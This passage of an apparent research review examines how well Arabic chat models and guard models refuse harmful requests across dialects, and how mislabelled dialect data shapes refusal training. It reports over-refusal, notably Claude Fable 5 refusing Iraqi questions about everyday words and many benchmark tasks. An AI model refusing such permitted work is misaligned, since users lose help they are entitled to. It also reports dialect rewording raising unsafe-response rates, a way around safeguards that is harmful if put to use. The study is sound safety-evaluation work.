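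Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation for the increases, because a model must understand most of a request to give real help with a crime. More likely, the models were trained on enough dialect to answer the requests but learned to refuse mainly from examples in other varieties or languages. A decrease is harder to interpret, because a muddled answer also counts as safe.

### Small categories with large effects

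Only 166 requests concern intellectual property, such as those for the full text of a copyrighted book or a company's internal documents. When ALLaM received them in Moroccan instead of MSA, 42 responses changed from safe to unsafe and 13 changed from unsafe to safe. The net increase of 29 unsafe responses adds 1.6 points to ALLaM's average unsafe rate across the eleven categories. Without this category, its Dialect Shift for Moroccan would be about −0.8 instead of +0.9.

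The average can be misleading here. In the published counts, ALLaM gave four fewer unsafe responses in Moroccan than in MSA across all 4,767 requests in the named categories. The average is still higher in Moroccan because every category has equal weight, so one intellectual property request counts about six times as much as one of the 1,046 hate requests. Equal weighting is reasonable if a developer wants to notice problems in rare categories, but it doesn't show how often a typical harmful request succeeds.

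The next table shows two of the categories that changed most, with the lowest and highest rates across the five dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues don't report Qwen 3.8's rate for weapons, a category that covers explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| | Intellectual property, MSA | Intellectual property, dialects | Weapons, MSA | Weapons, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 22.9% | 28.3–40.4% | 19.5% | 7.4–14.3% |
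| Fanar | 30.1% | 30.7–42.2% | 13.0% | 10.4–14.7% |
| Karnak | 62.7% | 59.6–63.9% | 42.9% | 50.2–59.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.0% | 17.5–33.1% | | |

ALLaM's mean shift of −0.8 comes almost entirely from the weapons category. Excluding intellectual property would reduce Fanar's shift for the Saudi dialect from 1.5 to about 0.5. The published figures imply that intellectual property accounts for between half and four fifths of Qwen 3.8's mean rise.

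Karnak's problem extends across more categories. Its largest shift is +5.1 for Lebanese, and it would still be about 3.9 without weapons requests. Its rate for non-violent crimes, such as fraud and hacking, rose from 23.2% in MSA to 34.0% in Moroccan, and its rate for privacy rose in all five dialects. Its rate for intellectual property hardly changed, but only because Karnak already failed to refuse most of these requests in MSA.

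### What translation may have changed

The comparison depends on the translations keeping the harmful intent. Native speakers evaluated only 120 requests, all in Egyptian. They rated the translations 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the intent and 4.59 for sounding like Egyptian rather than MSA with a few dialect words. Nobody has published a similar check for Moroccan or Lebanese, where the largest shifts occurred. Abdelnasser and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate a sample of translations made with the same method in all five dialects, and the average rating was 99 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro is from the same model family as the translator, however, so it may have missed the same mistakes.

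Rewording a request can change a model's response regardless of dialect. In the named categories, 483 of Karnak's responses changed from safe in MSA to unsafe in Lebanese, but 288 changed from unsafe to safe. Many of these changes probably result from the exact wording or from errors by the guard model, rather than from the dialect itself.

If rewording is as likely to turn an unsafe response safe as a safe one unsafe, the excess of 195 unsafe responses is still evidence of an effect of dialect. A simple control would test this assumption by having Gemini reword every request within MSA and sending the new versions to the same models. If unsafe responses increased as much as they did in Lebanese, dialect would not be the cause. The published results include no such control.

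Even accurate translations differ from what users write. A Moroccan user might use Arabizi or French words, and many of the requests came from English or Chinese datasets. Translations that stay too close to standard Arabic would also make the effect of dialect look smaller than it is.

### How reliable the guard models are

Two experts labelled 1,440 of the responses from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, and a third person settled disagreements. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared these labels with those of three guard models. The last three columns show the attack success rate across all six varieties, based on each guard model's labels.

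| Guard model | Agreement with people | Unsafe responses caught | ALLaM | Fanar | Karnak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Labeling every response safe would have matched human judgments 57.6% of the time, so PolyGuard was barely useful here. PolyGuard's labels ranked Karnak as the safest model, while those of the other two guard models ranked it as the least safe. A majority vote of the three guard models caught only 28.5% of the unsafe responses, because the two weak ones could outvote the good one.

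Qwen3Guard was the sensible choice for the main results, but its error rate varied by category. The published figures imply that people judged about 22% of the responses it flagged in this sample to be safe. It was wrong in 31 of 60 flags for child sexual exploitation but only three of 60 for intellectual property, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increases in the intellectual property category.

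Unsafe responses that Qwen3Guard missed are a bigger worry. Roughly 9% of the responses it passed in the sample were unsafe. The sample deliberately included many flagged responses, so this percentage may not hold for the whole benchmark. But Qwen3Guard passed more than 90% of all responses from ALLaM and Fanar, so if it missed unsafe responses even two percentage points more often for requests in one variety than in another, the error would exceed Fanar's mean shift.

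Of the 1,440 responses, 1,418 (98.5%) were in MSA, although five sixths of the requests were in dialect. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger ALLaM model, which generally understood dialect but tended to answer in MSA or a formal mixture. That test used only 23 prompts, each sent five times.

Because the chat models nearly always answered in MSA, any weakness Qwen3Guard has in dialect could hardly have affected its labels, which makes the comparison between varieties more reliable. But with only 22 responses in dialect, the check provides almost no evidence of how well guard models would work if chat models answered people in their own dialect. Developers who train their models to answer in dialect will need a new check.

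The human check included no responses from Qwen 3.8. Llama Guard 4 also classified more of the model's responses as unsafe in every dialect than in MSA, with the pooled rate rising from 0.3% in MSA to between 0.8% and 3.0% in the dialects. PolyGuard showed no consistent rise, but this is weak evidence against a rise because PolyGuard missed so many unsafe responses elsewhere.

### The ArabicDialectSafety response test

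The rates were much lower in the test that Zaghouani and colleagues ran on seven chat models. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and marked 60 of the 3,500 as unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar-v2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

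The human checker relabelled 242 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them, a kappa of only 0.44. Since GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe responses, Zaghouani and colleagues call the rates conservative.

It is hard to say how much higher the true rates are, because the 242 relabelled responses were probably not a random sample and their error rate can't be applied to the rest. A random sample of that size would have included about four responses that GPT-5.2 had marked unsafe, but a kappa of 0.44 at that level of agreement is possible only if GPT-5.2 had marked about 30 or more as unsafe.

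The pooled rates can't show whether dialect matters, and breaking them down by variety would hardly help because the counts are so small. If the 500 requests followed the dataset's proportions, only about 50 were Moroccan and 20 Algerian. Fanar gave only five unsafe responses across all six varieties.

Fanar's 1.0% shouldn't be compared directly with its 9.2% on SalamahBench, because the two tests used different requests and different judges. On SalamahBench, changing only the guard model used as the judge lowered Fanar's rate from 9.2% to 1.7%.

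### Harmless requests in dialect

A model could get a perfect score on both tests by refusing everything. To find out whether it can tell harmful from harmless requests in a dialect, researchers need to send it both. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested five fairly small models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts, with about half of the harmless ones on sensitive subjects. They used automatic translation to produce Egyptian, Levantine and Arabizi versions of each prompt.

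The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts it refused. The last row gives d′, a sensitivity measure that is higher when a model better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 17.1 / 94.8 | 45.0 / 70.0 |
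| Fanar 9B | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 5.2 / 88.1 | 3.3 / 43.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 22.1 / 88.6 | 49.6 / 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 5.8 / 78.1 | 14.6 / 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 5.6 / 77.1 | 8.3 / 30.0 |
| d′, lowest to highest model | 2.6–3.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 2.0–2.8 | 0.3–1.7 |

ALLaM refused practically the same share of harmful prompts in Egyptian as in MSA, but almost three times as many harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would not have shown this difference. The two Qwen models mostly failed in the other direction, by refusing fewer harmful prompts.

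All five models were worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts in both dialects than in MSA, and much worse in Arabizi. This pattern fits poor comprehension better than a simple difference in caution, which would raise or lower both refusal rates together. ALLaM is the clearest example, since it refused more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones in Arabizi. A model that understands the words could also show this pattern if its refusal training included too few dialect examples.

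The result may be relevant to SalamahBench, where ALLaM gave fewer unsafe responses in Egyptian than in MSA. The model may have detected harmful requests better in Egyptian, or it may have been more likely to refuse any Egyptian request, harmful or not. The second explanation remains a guess, because the two tests may have used different releases of ALLaM. Sending harmless requests to ALLaM 2 in the same six varieties would test that explanation.

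Bad translations don't seem to explain the Egyptian result. Annotators rated 27 of 30 Egyptian prompts as natural or mostly natural, and found only one that was invalid or had changed in meaning. The Arabizi results are less certain. Only 22 of 30 prompts sounded natural, and labels from the judge, a smaller Qwen3Guard, matched human labels on only 77.5% of responses, compared with 90% for Egyptian and 95% for Levantine.

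A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt and still give a harmless response. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that failed to refuse a harmful prompt properly. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some harmful content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. Qwen2.5 3B refused only 22.9% of harmful prompts in Arabizi, but it may not have given useful help with the other 77.1%. Only ten of the 44 responses were to Arabizi prompts, which is too few to tell.

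### Claude Fable 5 and everyday Iraqi words

A much larger model has also refused harmless dialect questions. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on questions that native speakers had written or approved in MSA and Iraqi Arabic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven Iraqi questions about the meaning of everyday words, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and a word for children. Anthropic's system gave "cyber" as the reason for each refusal, as though the questions were about hacking. The same seven refusals occurred in three separate runs, and none of the other 26 systems refused anything.

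Fable 5 refused six of the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions and none of the 20 in MSA. Alseelawi and Aljumaily argue that a safety system developed without a dialect can mistake that dialect's ordinary words for something suspicious. This is plausible, and refusing to explain the word for "now" is an error whatever the cause, but the evidence that dialect caused the refusals is limited. If Fable 5's refusal rate were 12% in both varieties, it would still refuse none of the 20 MSA questions about 8% of the time.

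Fable 5 also raises false alarms outside Arabic. When Anthropic released the model, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". A better test of dialect would ask Fable 5 the same word-meaning questions in Iraqi, Egyptian and MSA, with the same sentence around each word.

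Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 also describes extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so the Iraqi questions would be worth repeating on that model. *Mizan* also includes 50 open-ended safety questions in Iraqi, but human judges have not finished scoring the answers.

### A single score for a newer Arabic model

Jais 3 is a family of Arabic models released in November 2026. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that every Jais 3 model it gives results for refused more than 92% of the 1,254 harmful prompts in AraSafe, which native speakers wrote in MSA and several dialects. That is three to five percentage points more than the Jais 2 models refused. But as Abdelnasser and colleagues point out, AraSafe doesn't record which variety of Arabic each prompt is in. If a tenth of the prompts were Moroccan, a model could refuse only 60% of those and still reach 92% overall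 by refusing just under 96% of the rest.

The developers also tested Jais 3 for excessive refusal, using XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. They report a single accuracy figure for all 450 prompts, so a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little can get the same score. XSTest doesn't repeat the same prompts in different Arabic dialects, so it can't show whether Jais 3 is more likely to refuse a harmless question in Moroccan Arabic than in MSA.

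## What label error does to harmlessness and refusal training

A chat model that refuses harmless questions in Moroccan Arabic may have learned this from annotators who misread the dialect. Developers use safety labels when they filter pretraining text, write example refusals, rank pairs of responses and train guard models, and a wrong label does different damage at each stage. Most experiments on Arabic refusal training use MSA, so the effect of wrong dialect labels must partly be inferred.

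### What each mistake teaches

Developers often run a classifier over raw training text and remove whatever it flags as abusive. False positives remove harmless text, so the model trains on less of the dialect, and false negatives leave in abuse that the model can learn to imitate. Removing harmless text does the most harm where text is scarce. The Moroccan model that Khalak and colleagues tested was trained on 100 million tokens. A filter that wrongly removed 15% of them would take out 15 million, which is three quarters of the Algerian model's training data. Jokes, quarrels and talk about sex or religion are also the most likely to trigger a filter, and a model needs such text to learn the difference between teasing and abuse.

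Cleaning the raw text can still be worthwhile. *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on moderated Arabic text became safer and more helpful, and that mixing this text with ordinary text worked best.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model prompts and the responses it should give. A false positive pairs a harmless question with a refusal, and a false negative puts a harmful request among the prompts the model learns to answer. If most Moroccan prompts in the training data end in refusal, the model may also learn to treat Moroccan vocabulary itself as a sign of harm.

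Developers then show the model two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some train a reward model on these pairs, which learns to score responses, and then train the chat model to earn high scores. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. A false positive ranks a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless question, and a false negative ranks harmful help above a refusal. In the idealised mathematics of DPO, with only two possible responses,

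new odds of refusing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of pairs that favour refusal, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Zbib and colleagues used a β of 0.1. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts that contain a certain Moroccan idiom, and annotators who misread it prefer the refusal in 60% of pairs. The odds of refusing rise about 58-fold, and the model ends up refusing 75% of these prompts. If the annotators prefer the refusal in only 40% of pairs, the model almost never refuses. Real training stops well before it fits the rankings perfectly, so the true effect would be smaller. But a misreading shared by most annotators could do more damage here than in example refusals, where a model tends to copy the proportions it sees.

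A guard model screens conversations while people use the system, so its false positives block harmless conversations even when the chat model would have answered well, and its false negatives let harm through. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a guard for Arabic and English that scores each response separately for harmlessness and fit with Arab cultural norms. Developers also use guards and other language models to label training data and test finished models, so the same misreading can spoil the training examples and go unnoticed in the test.

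### An invented case with 10,000 prompts

The following figures are invented. A developer collects 10,000 prompts in one dialect, 1,000 of them harmful, and two groups of annotators decide which ones the model should learn to refuse. The first group often misreads the dialect, and the second understands it better.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 80% | 90% |
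| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Refusal examples | 800 + 450 = 1,250 | 900 + 180 = 1,080 |
| Harmless share of the refusal examples | 36% | 17% |
| Harmful prompts left among those to answer | 200 of 8,750 | 100 of 8,920 |

The first group flags only 5% of harmless prompts, but these outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so more than a third of its refusals are mistakes. The second group does better mostly because it flags fewer harmless prompts. If the first group caught 90% of harmful prompts instead of 80%, but still flagged 5% of harmless ones, 33% of its refusals would be wrong. If it still caught 80% but flagged only 2% of harmless prompts, the figure would be 18%.

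The proportion of harmful prompts affects the error rate among refusals as much as the annotators' skill does. If half of the prompts were harmful, only 6% of the first group's refusals would be wrong. Misreading dialect is therefore a bigger danger when developers label ordinary user traffic than when they commission prompts that are mostly harmful.

A real judge has made errors on this scale. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's judgments with a native speaker's on 300 responses to Arabic questions. The published rates imply that 31 responses were harmful. GPT-4o flagged 23 of them and 19 of the 269 harmless ones, so 45% of its flags were wrong.

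The developer could have a native speaker check only the flagged prompts, which would take 1,250 readings instead of 10,000. If the speaker clears 90% of the first group's 450 false flags and mistakenly clears 5% of the 800 correct ones, 805 refusal examples remain, of which under 6% are harmless. This check doesn't find the 200 harmful prompts that the first group missed. To find those, the developer would need native speakers to read the unflagged prompts too, perhaps starting with the most dialectal, as under the ALDi routing rule.

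It is uncertain how much harm 450 wrong refusals would do, but models learn to refuse quickly. When Zbib and colleagues trained five models only on refusals of harmful MSA prompts, three of them refused at least 96% of harmless prompts after ten training steps, or about 320 examples. The two Qwen models took about 960 examples to pass 80%. Even a mixture of 5% refusals and 95% helpful answers raised refusals of harmless prompts in three of the five models, for example from 8% to 19% in Qwen2.5 7B. The training refusals were responses to prompts from a dataset of harmful requests. Attaching refusals to harmless dialect questions would probably make models refuse even more harmless prompts, at least in that dialect.

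### What developers of Arabic models disclose

*Jais 2* (2026) describes in unusual detail the safety data behind a family of Arabic models. The data include a collection of offensive language and a set of generated questions with safe answers. The table compares these with FanarGuard's data and with two datasets that developers mainly use for testing.

| Data | Where the prompts or texts came from | Who labelled them | Dialect tags |
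|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard, harmlessness | English datasets, machine-translated | A panel of language models | None reported |
| *Jais 2*, offensive language | 30 public Arabic datasets | The original annotators, with a language model as checker | None reported |
| *Jais 2*, questions and answers | Generated by a language model | No separate labelling | None reported |
| Arabic Safeguard | Translated from Chinese, plus new questions | The people who wrote them | None |
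| AraSafe, human-written part | Arabic speakers using a web page | Two people per prompt | Accounts differ |

Fatehkia and colleagues translated their English examples with Google Translate because chat models often refuse to translate unsafe text. The panel scored each prompt and response from 1 to 5 in only one language, and the researchers copied the score to the other version. FanarGuard's training data therefore rely on the assumption that labels transfer between English and Arabic. That assumption is reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but it fails when translation changes the meaning. Three people who checked more than 200 translations gave them an average of 4.49 out of 5, though one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

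The researchers used the panel's lowest rating as the cultural score and the average rating as the harmlessness score. If three judges give a response 5 and one gives it 2, the average is 4.25 but the cultural score is 2. A single judge's misreading is enough to make an acceptable response look like a violation. The topics came partly from complaints by users of the Fanar chat service, and the researchers state that they did not try to model differences between Arab communities.

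They also compared FanarGuard's cultural scores with those of three human annotators on 1,448 responses. On average, the largest version's scores were 0.79 points from the mean of all three annotators' scores, and an individual annotator's scores were 0.80 points from the mean of the other two. FanarGuard had a slightly easier target because its scores were compared with a mean of three people's scores instead of two.

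*Fanar 2.0* (2026) presents FanarGuard as a complement to the chat model's own safety training. An earlier report, *Fanar* (2025), covers model-based filtering of text, translation from English into MSA and synthetic training data. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, Fanar's developers fine-tune the model in several rounds and then use preference pairs, but don't explicitly target risks specific to Arabic. They describe the public accounts of ALLaM similarly. *ALLaM* (2024) mentions extensive safety training during alignment and warns that toxic text may remain in the training data.

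The Jais 2 team rejected public datasets with noticeable labelling errors and merged the rest into 205,125 examples. Where the same text had two different labels, they kept the more complete label. This may favour "offensive", because their scheme divides offensive texts into several types but does not subdivide harmless ones. They then used a language model to generate an explanation in MSA for each text's label and to indicate whether it agreed with the label. They dropped the texts where it disagreed, which left 136,393 examples.

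This check probably catches many careless labels, but it also lets the language model overrule native speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice that all three annotators in MuDAS had accepted. A checker that did the same would delete such comments as labelling errors, leaving the new model with fewer examples of harmless religious advice. It could also delete correctly labelled Moroccan comments that it had misread. Since the checker saw the existing label first, it may also have accepted some wrong labels.

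The generated set contains about 116,000 questions and answers, 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as elections, minorities and wars. The questions are often accusatory, to teach the model to respond calmly to accusations. The team wrote instructions for each of 30 types of risk. The instructions for social inequality include citing government programmes and explaining the reasons for policies, which could teach the model to defend governments.

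Jais 2 also has an optional safety prompt, which raised the larger model's share of safe answers to regional questions from 88.7% to 99.1% when answers were judged from a government's perspective. Part of the improvement may be evasion, because the Arabic version of the prompt instructs the model to keep political answers short and general and to avoid naming any side, and the scoring rules accept a refusal in place of a balanced answer.

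### AraSafe and the Arabic Safeguard questions

AraSafe's human-written part has about 12,000 prompts, of which 1,254 are harmful, close to the one in ten in the invented case. Zbib and colleagues describe it as mostly MSA. Abdelnasser and colleagues found no labels for each prompt's variety of Arabic, while Zaghouani and colleagues list five regional groups detected by software. Both accounts could be right if AraSafe's creators used the software to describe the collection but didn't release a tag for each prompt. Even if they did release them, automatic tags would be a weak basis for comparing dialects.

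AraSafe also has a machine-written part. *Jais 2* reports that the whole collection has about 24,000 prompts, with 45% labelled safe. That is roughly 10,800 prompts, almost exactly the number labelled safe in the human-written part, so nearly all the machine-written prompts must be labelled harmful. A classifier could do well on the full collection just by recognising machine-written text.

The 7-billion-parameter ALLaM model was 45% accurate on this task, the same as if it had called every prompt safe. But Zbib and colleagues found that it refused 86% of the harmful human-written prompts, so a model that refuses fairly reliably may still not be fit to label data.

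The Arabic Safeguard dataset has 5,799 questions. For 2,726, a Chinese speaker translated Chinese questions into English and an Arabic speaker translated the English into Arabic. The researchers also replaced local references, so that an insult to a teammate named Wang Cong became an insult to Omar, and a stereotype about people in Shandong became one about Upper Egyptians. The other 3,073 questions concern sensitive subjects in Arab countries. *Jais 2* credits these to 22 native speakers, but Ashraf and colleagues write that one native speaker drafted them with 22 countries in mind. If Ashraf and colleagues are right, one person's sense of what is sensitive shaped more than half of the dataset.

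Most questions in the dataset come in three versions: a direct harmful one, a disguised one, and a harmless one that keeps the sensitive words. The harmless versions make the dataset useful for detecting excessive refusal, but Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully capture differences in dialect and norms between Arab countries.

### Refusal training from MSA to Arabizi

Zbib and colleagues came closest to testing whether refusal training transfers between forms of Arabic. They trained five models on harmful prompts translated into MSA, mixed with harmless ones, and chose a version of each model that refused about 90% or more of the harmful AraSafe prompts. They then tested those versions on 730 Arabizi prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful ones refused.

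| | AraSafe, before | AraSafe, after | Arabizi, before | Arabizi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 |

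Refusals of harmful prompts rose by an average of 16 percentage points on AraSafe and 9 in Arabizi, so a little over half of the gain carried over. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and the judge was less accurate on Arabizi. Some of the gain also came from greater caution. Llama's refusals rose by 4.8 points on harmful Arabizi prompts but by 7.5 points on harmless ones, and its ability to tell them apart (d′) hardly changed. Fanar improved on both counts.

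Zbib and colleagues suspect that training only on MSA prompts limited the gains, but they had no models trained on native Arabizi for comparison. They also don't report how the trained models did on Egyptian or Levantine Arabic. Arabizi changes the script as well as the spelling, so training could transfer better to dialects written in Arabic script. The untrained models were closer to their MSA scores in both dialects than in Arabizi.

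Training on preference pairs had no consistent effect on refusals, even in MSA. When Zbib and colleagues trained the models further with DPO, Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer harmless AraSafe prompts (13.7% instead of 18.6%) and fewer harmful ones (89.5% instead of 92.4%). Llama refused more of both. A developer therefore can't assume that the same pairs, even with perfect labels, will make every model more cautious or every model less cautious.

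The researchers also looked for a "refusal direction" in each model, a pattern of internal activity that tends to be stronger for harmful prompts. They derived it from translated MSA prompts, and it ranked a random harmful AraSafe prompt above a random harmless one 91% to 96% of the time. In Qwen2.5 7B, a cut-off on this signal flagged 83% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Before refusal training, the model had refused 70% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the harmless ones, so it apparently detected harm in some prompts that it did not refuse.

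Zbib and colleagues report this signal only for AraSafe. Measuring it on Moroccan prompts could help separate the possible causes of failed transfer. A strong signal with few refusals would mean the model had detected the harm but not learned to refuse in Moroccan. A weak signal would suggest it had not understood the prompts.

### What tests in other languages add

Guard models trained mainly on English offer a simpler test of transfer. Fatehkia and colleagues translated five safety benchmarks into Arabic and compared average F1 scores:

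| Guard model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard (7B), trained on many languages | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FanarGuard (2B), trained on Arabic and English | 0.84 | 0.82 |

MD-Judge and WildGuard were the best guards in English and the worst in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 performed almost as well in Arabic as in English, although Arabic isn't one of its officially supported languages. Fatehkia and colleagues attribute this to the Llama 3 family's better multilingual ability. A guard's underlying model seems to need to work well in a new language before its safety training can transfer to that language.

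Tests of chat models support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Ashraf and colleagues found that five models gave harmful responses to 25–56% of the Arabic questions, compared with under 4% in English and Chinese. More than half of the Arabic questions were about regional politics and culture, and the study used separate rules to judge harm in the responses to them. On the general questions alone, the range was 15–35%.

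The Jais 2 team checked a sample by hand and found that many responses labelled unsafe were harmless. Their own models would score better on a more lenient test, but Ashraf and colleagues also found false flags in their own check of GPT-4o, which makes the complaint credible. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, used human judges instead and also concluded that safety training does not readily transfer across languages.

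These results are indirect evidence about dialects. A model that has learned MSA has also learned much of Egyptian vocabulary and grammar, so safety training could transfer more easily between them than from English to Arabic. But a model can misinterpret familiar words when they mean something else in a dialect, as *marra* does in Egypt, whereas an English-trained guard is unlikely to mistake an Arabic word for an English one. Translated benchmarks also keep the original labels, so they can show that a guard failed to recognise a threat in Arabic, but not whether Egyptians and Moroccans would agree that it was a threat.

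### Choices for people who build the data

Zbib and colleagues' results support using translated prompts for MSA, because models trained on them refused most harmful prompts written by Arabic speakers. Whether translated dialect prompts work as well as native ones is untested. Translation is cheap and keeps the same request in every variety, but it can miss the insults and euphemisms people use. Native writers supply those, but separate teams may apply different standards of safety, as seems to have happened in the ArabicDialectSafety data. A fair test would be to train three copies of one model, one on MSA prompts, one on translated Moroccan prompts and one on the same number of native Moroccan prompts, then test each on new prompts written by other Moroccans.

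The evidence for including harmless prompts is better. In an MSA experiment, models trained only on refusals soon refused almost everything. This suggests that harmful Moroccan prompts should come with harmless Moroccan ones, because otherwise the dialect itself predicts refusal. The harmless prompts should also cover the same topics as the harmful ones and use some of the same alarming words, as in the Arabic Safeguard dataset.

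Asking for clarification is sometimes the best response to an ambiguous prompt. For *Jais 3*, developers generated 20,000 example responses to misspellings with more than one plausible meaning, intending to teach the model to ask what the user meant when a guess could mislead. They left these examples out of the final fine-tuning because the model no longer had this weakness. The same method might help with words that are harmless in one dialect and offensive in another, though nobody has reported trying it.

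A developer also has to decide whether a guard should use the same cut-off in every variety. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guard's scores for harmful and harmless MSA prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and that the harmful average is 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless one. A cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless average catches 84% of the harmful prompts and flags 7% of the harmless ones. If every Moroccan score is half a standard deviation too high, false flags rise to 16%, and raising the Moroccan cut-off by the same amount brings them back to 7%. But if the guard handles Moroccan poorly and the gap between the averages shrinks to 1.5 standard deviations, catching 84% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging 31% of the harmless ones. No cut-off could then restore both figures, so the guard would need better training.

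Separate cut-offs also require the system to recognise the dialect, which software often gets wrong. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, took the simpler approach of training an earlier Jais model to sort prompts into safe MSA, unsafe MSA, safe dialect and unsafe dialect, then using only the safe or unsafe part of the answer. The model won a competition in detecting harmful prompts, with 93.6–99.8% accuracy across six varieties. The larger model and extra AraSafe prompts may explain some of this success. When Zaghouani and colleagues instead put the name of the dialect in front of each prompt, MARBERTv2's Macro-F1 for telling safe from unsafe stayed at 0.95.

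Stricter cut-offs and heavier refusal training both make models refuse more harmless prompts. On AraSafe, raising the target from 90% to 95% of harmful prompts refused increased the share of harmless prompts refused by 8 to 23 percentage points in the four models that could reach the higher target. A developer who sets a single high target for all varieties should therefore check how many harmless prompts the model refuses in each.

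### Dangerous help and contested speech

A request for help with poisoning someone is harmful in both Cairo and Casablanca. If annotators disagree, one of them has probably misread it, so it makes sense to consult a native speaker and keep a single label. That label should apply in every variety of Arabic as long as the meaning stays the same.

Ashraf and colleagues describe a different kind of disagreement. When asked how the Lebanese government could fight corruption, Jais offered to describe some strategies. GPT-4o judged the response safe under criteria written from the government's perspective and unsafe under criteria written from the opposition's. Under the opposition's criteria, GPT-4o had to check whether the response confirmed claims of misgovernment, and it decided that the response did not. A native speaker's understanding of the exchange would not settle which label was right.

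For contested speech, keeping each annotator's vote and country is better, though this advice is largely inference. Soft labels brought classifiers closer to Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. They would therefore be a poor choice for requests about poisons, where the model should be confident. A developer could use single labels for dangerous requests and vote shares for contested speech, and score each separately, much as FanarGuard separates harmlessness from culture.

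A developer who knows the vote share still has to decide what the chat model should write. If four in ten annotators object to an answer about the hijab, refusing 40% of the time would satisfy neither side. The developer could instead train the model to give an informative answer that acknowledges the disagreement.

The rule for combining votes also becomes more important as developers include more communities. Suppose annotators from each of ten countries independently object to a random 5% of acceptable answers. A rule that keeps the strictest judgement, as FanarGuard's does for culture, would count about 40% of the acceptable answers as violations. A majority rule would pass nearly all of them, but it would also overrule any one country whose people had good reason to object.
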